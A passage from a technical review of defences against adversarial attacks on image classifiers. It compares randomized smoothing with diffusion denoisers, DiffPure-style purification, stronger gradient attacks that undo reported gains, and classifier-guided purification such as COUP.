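| The tested level only | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The standard full range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Training a denoiser on a single noise level, as Salman and colleagues did, works less well than training it on the full range, even when the test uses that same level. At σ = 0.5, using the full range added 12 points without any information from a classifier. Training at other noise levels seems to teach the network more about what images look like.

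This suggests why a better image model may not need an explicit alignment term. The ideal output under squared error is the average of the possible clean images, and guidance helps mainly when a real network falls short of it. A large diffusion model should come closer to that average than a small DnCNN. At moderate noise levels, almost all the plausible originals belong to the same class, so their average usually does too. At high noise levels, they may belong to several classes, and a low pixel error is no longer good evidence that the label is preserved.

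Carlini and colleagues never fine-tuned the diffusion model on a stability loss, so their results don't prove that alignment is unnecessary or show how much this fine-tuning would have added. They did fine-tune the classifiers on denoised images, which removes some of the mismatch by adapting the classifier instead of the denoiser. This raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy by 6 to 10 points, so the denoised images had still differed from clean ones in ways that affected the classifier's predictions.

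### One step or many

Diffusion models normally denoise in many steps and add a little fresh noise after each. This produces sharper images, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on the blurrier images produced by denoising in one step. When the noise was heavy, the many-step process tended to add convincing details that belonged to a different class. Each addition of fresh noise also destroys some information about the original image.

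The one-step output is blurry because it is close to an average of possible images. *DiffSmooth* (2023) proves that one-step denoising approximates the mean of the images that a continuous-time diffusion model would generate from the same input. Its method adds a second, local round of smoothing after purification, and the paper reports higher certified robustness than eight earlier methods.

A sharper image can be easier to classify than such an average. When Carlini and colleagues used a many-step sampler that adds no fresh noise instead of one-step denoising, the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on noisy images at σ = 1.0 rose from 35.8% to 53.8%. The vision transformer's rose only from 50.8% to 54.0%, probably because it was already better at classifying blurred images. If the one-step output is close to the true mean, the sharper images should have a larger squared error on average. This would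 be another example of accuracy improving while pixel error gets worse, this time with random noise and no attack.

### What the noise costs

Stronger noise certifies larger radii but lowers accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show both effects:

| σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
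| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because a sample of 10,000 copies can certify only up to a certain radius, so they don't mean that an attack would succeed on every image. At σ = 0.25, accuracy is 6 points below BEiT's 88.6% on clean images, and at σ = 1.0 it is 29 points below. At radius 3, certified accuracy is 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that, with so much noise, the model fills the picture with content from the wrong class.

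Certification is also slow. At the reported speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes. For ImageNet, at 1.5 seconds per copy, 10,000 copies would take about four hours. A defender who wants a prediction without a certificate can use far fewer copies.

*Beyond Classification* (2025) tries the same defence on other tasks. It feeds the denoised images to general-purpose vision models and tests several downstream tasks, noise levels and attacks.

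### Purification without a vote

Diffusion purification also uses random noise and a denoiser. DiffPure, introduced by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, adds noise to the image once, removes it over many small steps and classifies the result. This kind of defence has no certificate, so its accuracy under attack can only be measured against particular attacks, and a better attack can lower it.

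The central choice is how much noise to add. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of adversarial and clean images become steadily more alike as noise increases, so enough noise would remove the effect of any attack, but it would also obscure the object in the picture. On CIFAR-10 they use a tenth of the full diffusion process, which amounts to noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255 per colour value, more than five times the attack's limit of 8/255.

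A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one:

‖D(x') − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here γ grows with the amount of noise, C₁ depends on the number of pixels and the desired confidence, and C₂ limits the size of the diffusion model's corrections. Nie and colleagues use the bound to argue against adding too much noise. But the bound is smallest at γ = 0, when there is no purification and the distance is ‖δ‖. The theorem therefore cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original, and Liu and Wei later found that it usually moves the image further away.

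In DiffPure's first results, it protected classifiers better than adversarial training did. The tests used AutoAttack on 512 test images, with gradients computed through the purifier and averaged over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 70.64% with DiffPure and 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 40.93% with DiffPure, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 37.89%.

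DiffPure also does not depend on a particular kind of attack, because the diffusion model's training includes no attacks. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier scored 49.0% on the type of perturbation it was trained on, but only 4.8% on an attack that slightly warps the image. DiffPure scored 70.0% and 55.0% on the same two tests.

When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Much of the measured robustness apparently came from the randomness, which might have given real protection or might only have made the gradients too erratic for the attack to work well.

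### Stricter attacks on purifiers

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that weak attacks explained much of DiffPure's apparent strength. An attacker needs the gradient of the whole purification process, but storing every intermediate image to compute it takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues had avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on a numerical solver.

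Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a version of the process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Although approximate, this gradient produced a much stronger attack. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy in their tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The BPDA attack replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
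| AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| PGD, gradients through the shorter process | 46.84% |

The last attack took 200 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. Under PGD, the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design scored 66.01%, which reversed the ranking in Nie and colleagues' comparison. AutoAttack was a poor test here, but for perturbations limited to a total length of 0.5, the choice of attack mattered little, with 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under PGD.

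Lee and Kim found that, under the stronger attack, purification lowered one adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and more noise lowered it further. This also contradicts Nie and colleagues, who had found that purification made an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

Their own purifier repeats the process eight times, starting with little noise and ending with more. It reached 55.82% on CIFAR-10, better than DiffPure but still behind adversarial training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 42.15%, slightly ahead of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 (39.11%), though the ImageNet attack on the purifiers used only 20 steps.

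Other researchers also found the early tests too weak. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss on the intermediate images to disrupt purification before it finishes, and reports large gains over previous attacks. *ADBM* (2024) computes the full gradient by recalculating intermediate values as needed instead of storing them, and describes the computation as worthwhile "to avoid a false sense of security on DiffPure".

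### Preserving pixels or preserving the prediction

A purifier that adds noise can lose details that the classifier needs. One remedy is to steer each denoising step so that the result stays similar to the input. GDMP, a purifier of this kind, did well under BPDA, but Lee and Kim's stronger attack gave a very different result:

| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
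| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM, a measure of structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Both kinds of guidance improved accuracy on clean images but made the defence much weaker under PGD. This loss of robustness did not appear at all under BPDA. The purifier has only the attacked image for comparison, so keeping its output close to that image also preserves the perturbation. Reconstruction training doesn't have this problem, because its target is the clean image.

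Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, steer by the classifier's confidence instead. Their method, COUP, takes an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier and changes only the purification steps. An ordinary diffusion model moves the image towards higher values of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the image. COUP moves it towards higher values of

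log p(x) + λ · log (the classifier's highest class probability for x)

The second term pushes the image away from the decision boundary, which purification can otherwise cross, especially if images near the boundary are common. The best value of λ was 1. If all classes are equally common, the sum is then the probability of the image given its predicted class, up to a constant. COUP also skips adding noise first, which Zhang and colleagues consider unhelpful, and denoises the attacked image directly.

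COUP's gains over DiffPure were modest. In defence-aware tests with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, COUP scored 73.05% and DiffPure 70.64% at 8/255. With the perturbation's length limited to 0.5, the scores were 83.13% and 78.58%. Accuracy on clean images rose by 1 to 1.6 points. All these results come from 512 images, so the difference at 8/255 amounts to about 12 images.

Zhang and colleagues also compute COUP's attack gradients with the adjoint method, which is a more serious problem. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure lost 27 points under PGD when they replaced that method, more than ten times COUP's advantage at 8/255. We can't tell from the published comparison whether COUP would keep its lead under the stronger attack.

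Chen and Lu's objection to the "anti-adversary" layer also seems to apply to COUP. If the attack has already succeeded, raising the classifier's confidence should strengthen the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues examined 14 images on which an attack had defeated purification without guidance. With guidance, the probability of the true class rose quickly at the start, and the classifier eventually labeled the images correctly. But the attacks targeted the unguided purifier, so they were not designed to exploit the guidance.

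In a one-dimensional simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that guidance made a point less likely to cross the boundary between two overlapping classes, but the benefit became unreliable when they added errors to the classifier. Guidance during purification therefore depends on the classifier being roughly right near the attacked image, where the attacker tries to make it wrong. Salman and colleagues' stability loss avoids this problem because it takes its labels from clean images during training.

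### Attacks that resemble natural variation

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested purifiers on attacks concentrated in particular frequencies and still found a tradeoff in how much noise to add. On ImageNet, *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) found that more noise generally made purification more robust but lowered accuracy on clean images.

DiffBreak, a newer attack introduced by Kassis and colleagues in 2025, is much more damaging. It changes the image mainly at low frequencies and limits how different the picture looks, with no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for both one-step diffusion denoising and a version of DiffPure.

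A denoiser trained on reconstruction error learns to preserve the directions in which natural images vary most, including broad changes in brightness and shading. It is therefore likely to preserve adversarial perturbations in those directions too. Adding enough noise to remove them also erases genuine image content.

The evidence comes from just 64 images in each of three trials, and *TARO* proposes a rival purifier that did substantially better in the same test. The result doesn't contradict the certificates for one-step denoising, because those apply to a majority vote over many noisy copies and only to perturbations within a stated length. DiffBreak doesn't limit the length of its perturbations.

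*CLIPure* (2025) purifies an image in the space where it is classified rather than in pixel space, so it does not reconstruct the picture. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, turns an image into a vector and compares the vector's direction with those of candidate labels such as "a photo of a dog". The purifier adjusts the image's vector to make it more probable, rescaling it to length 1 because only its direction affects the label. The paper measures the method's robustness with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 13 datasets but does not certify it.
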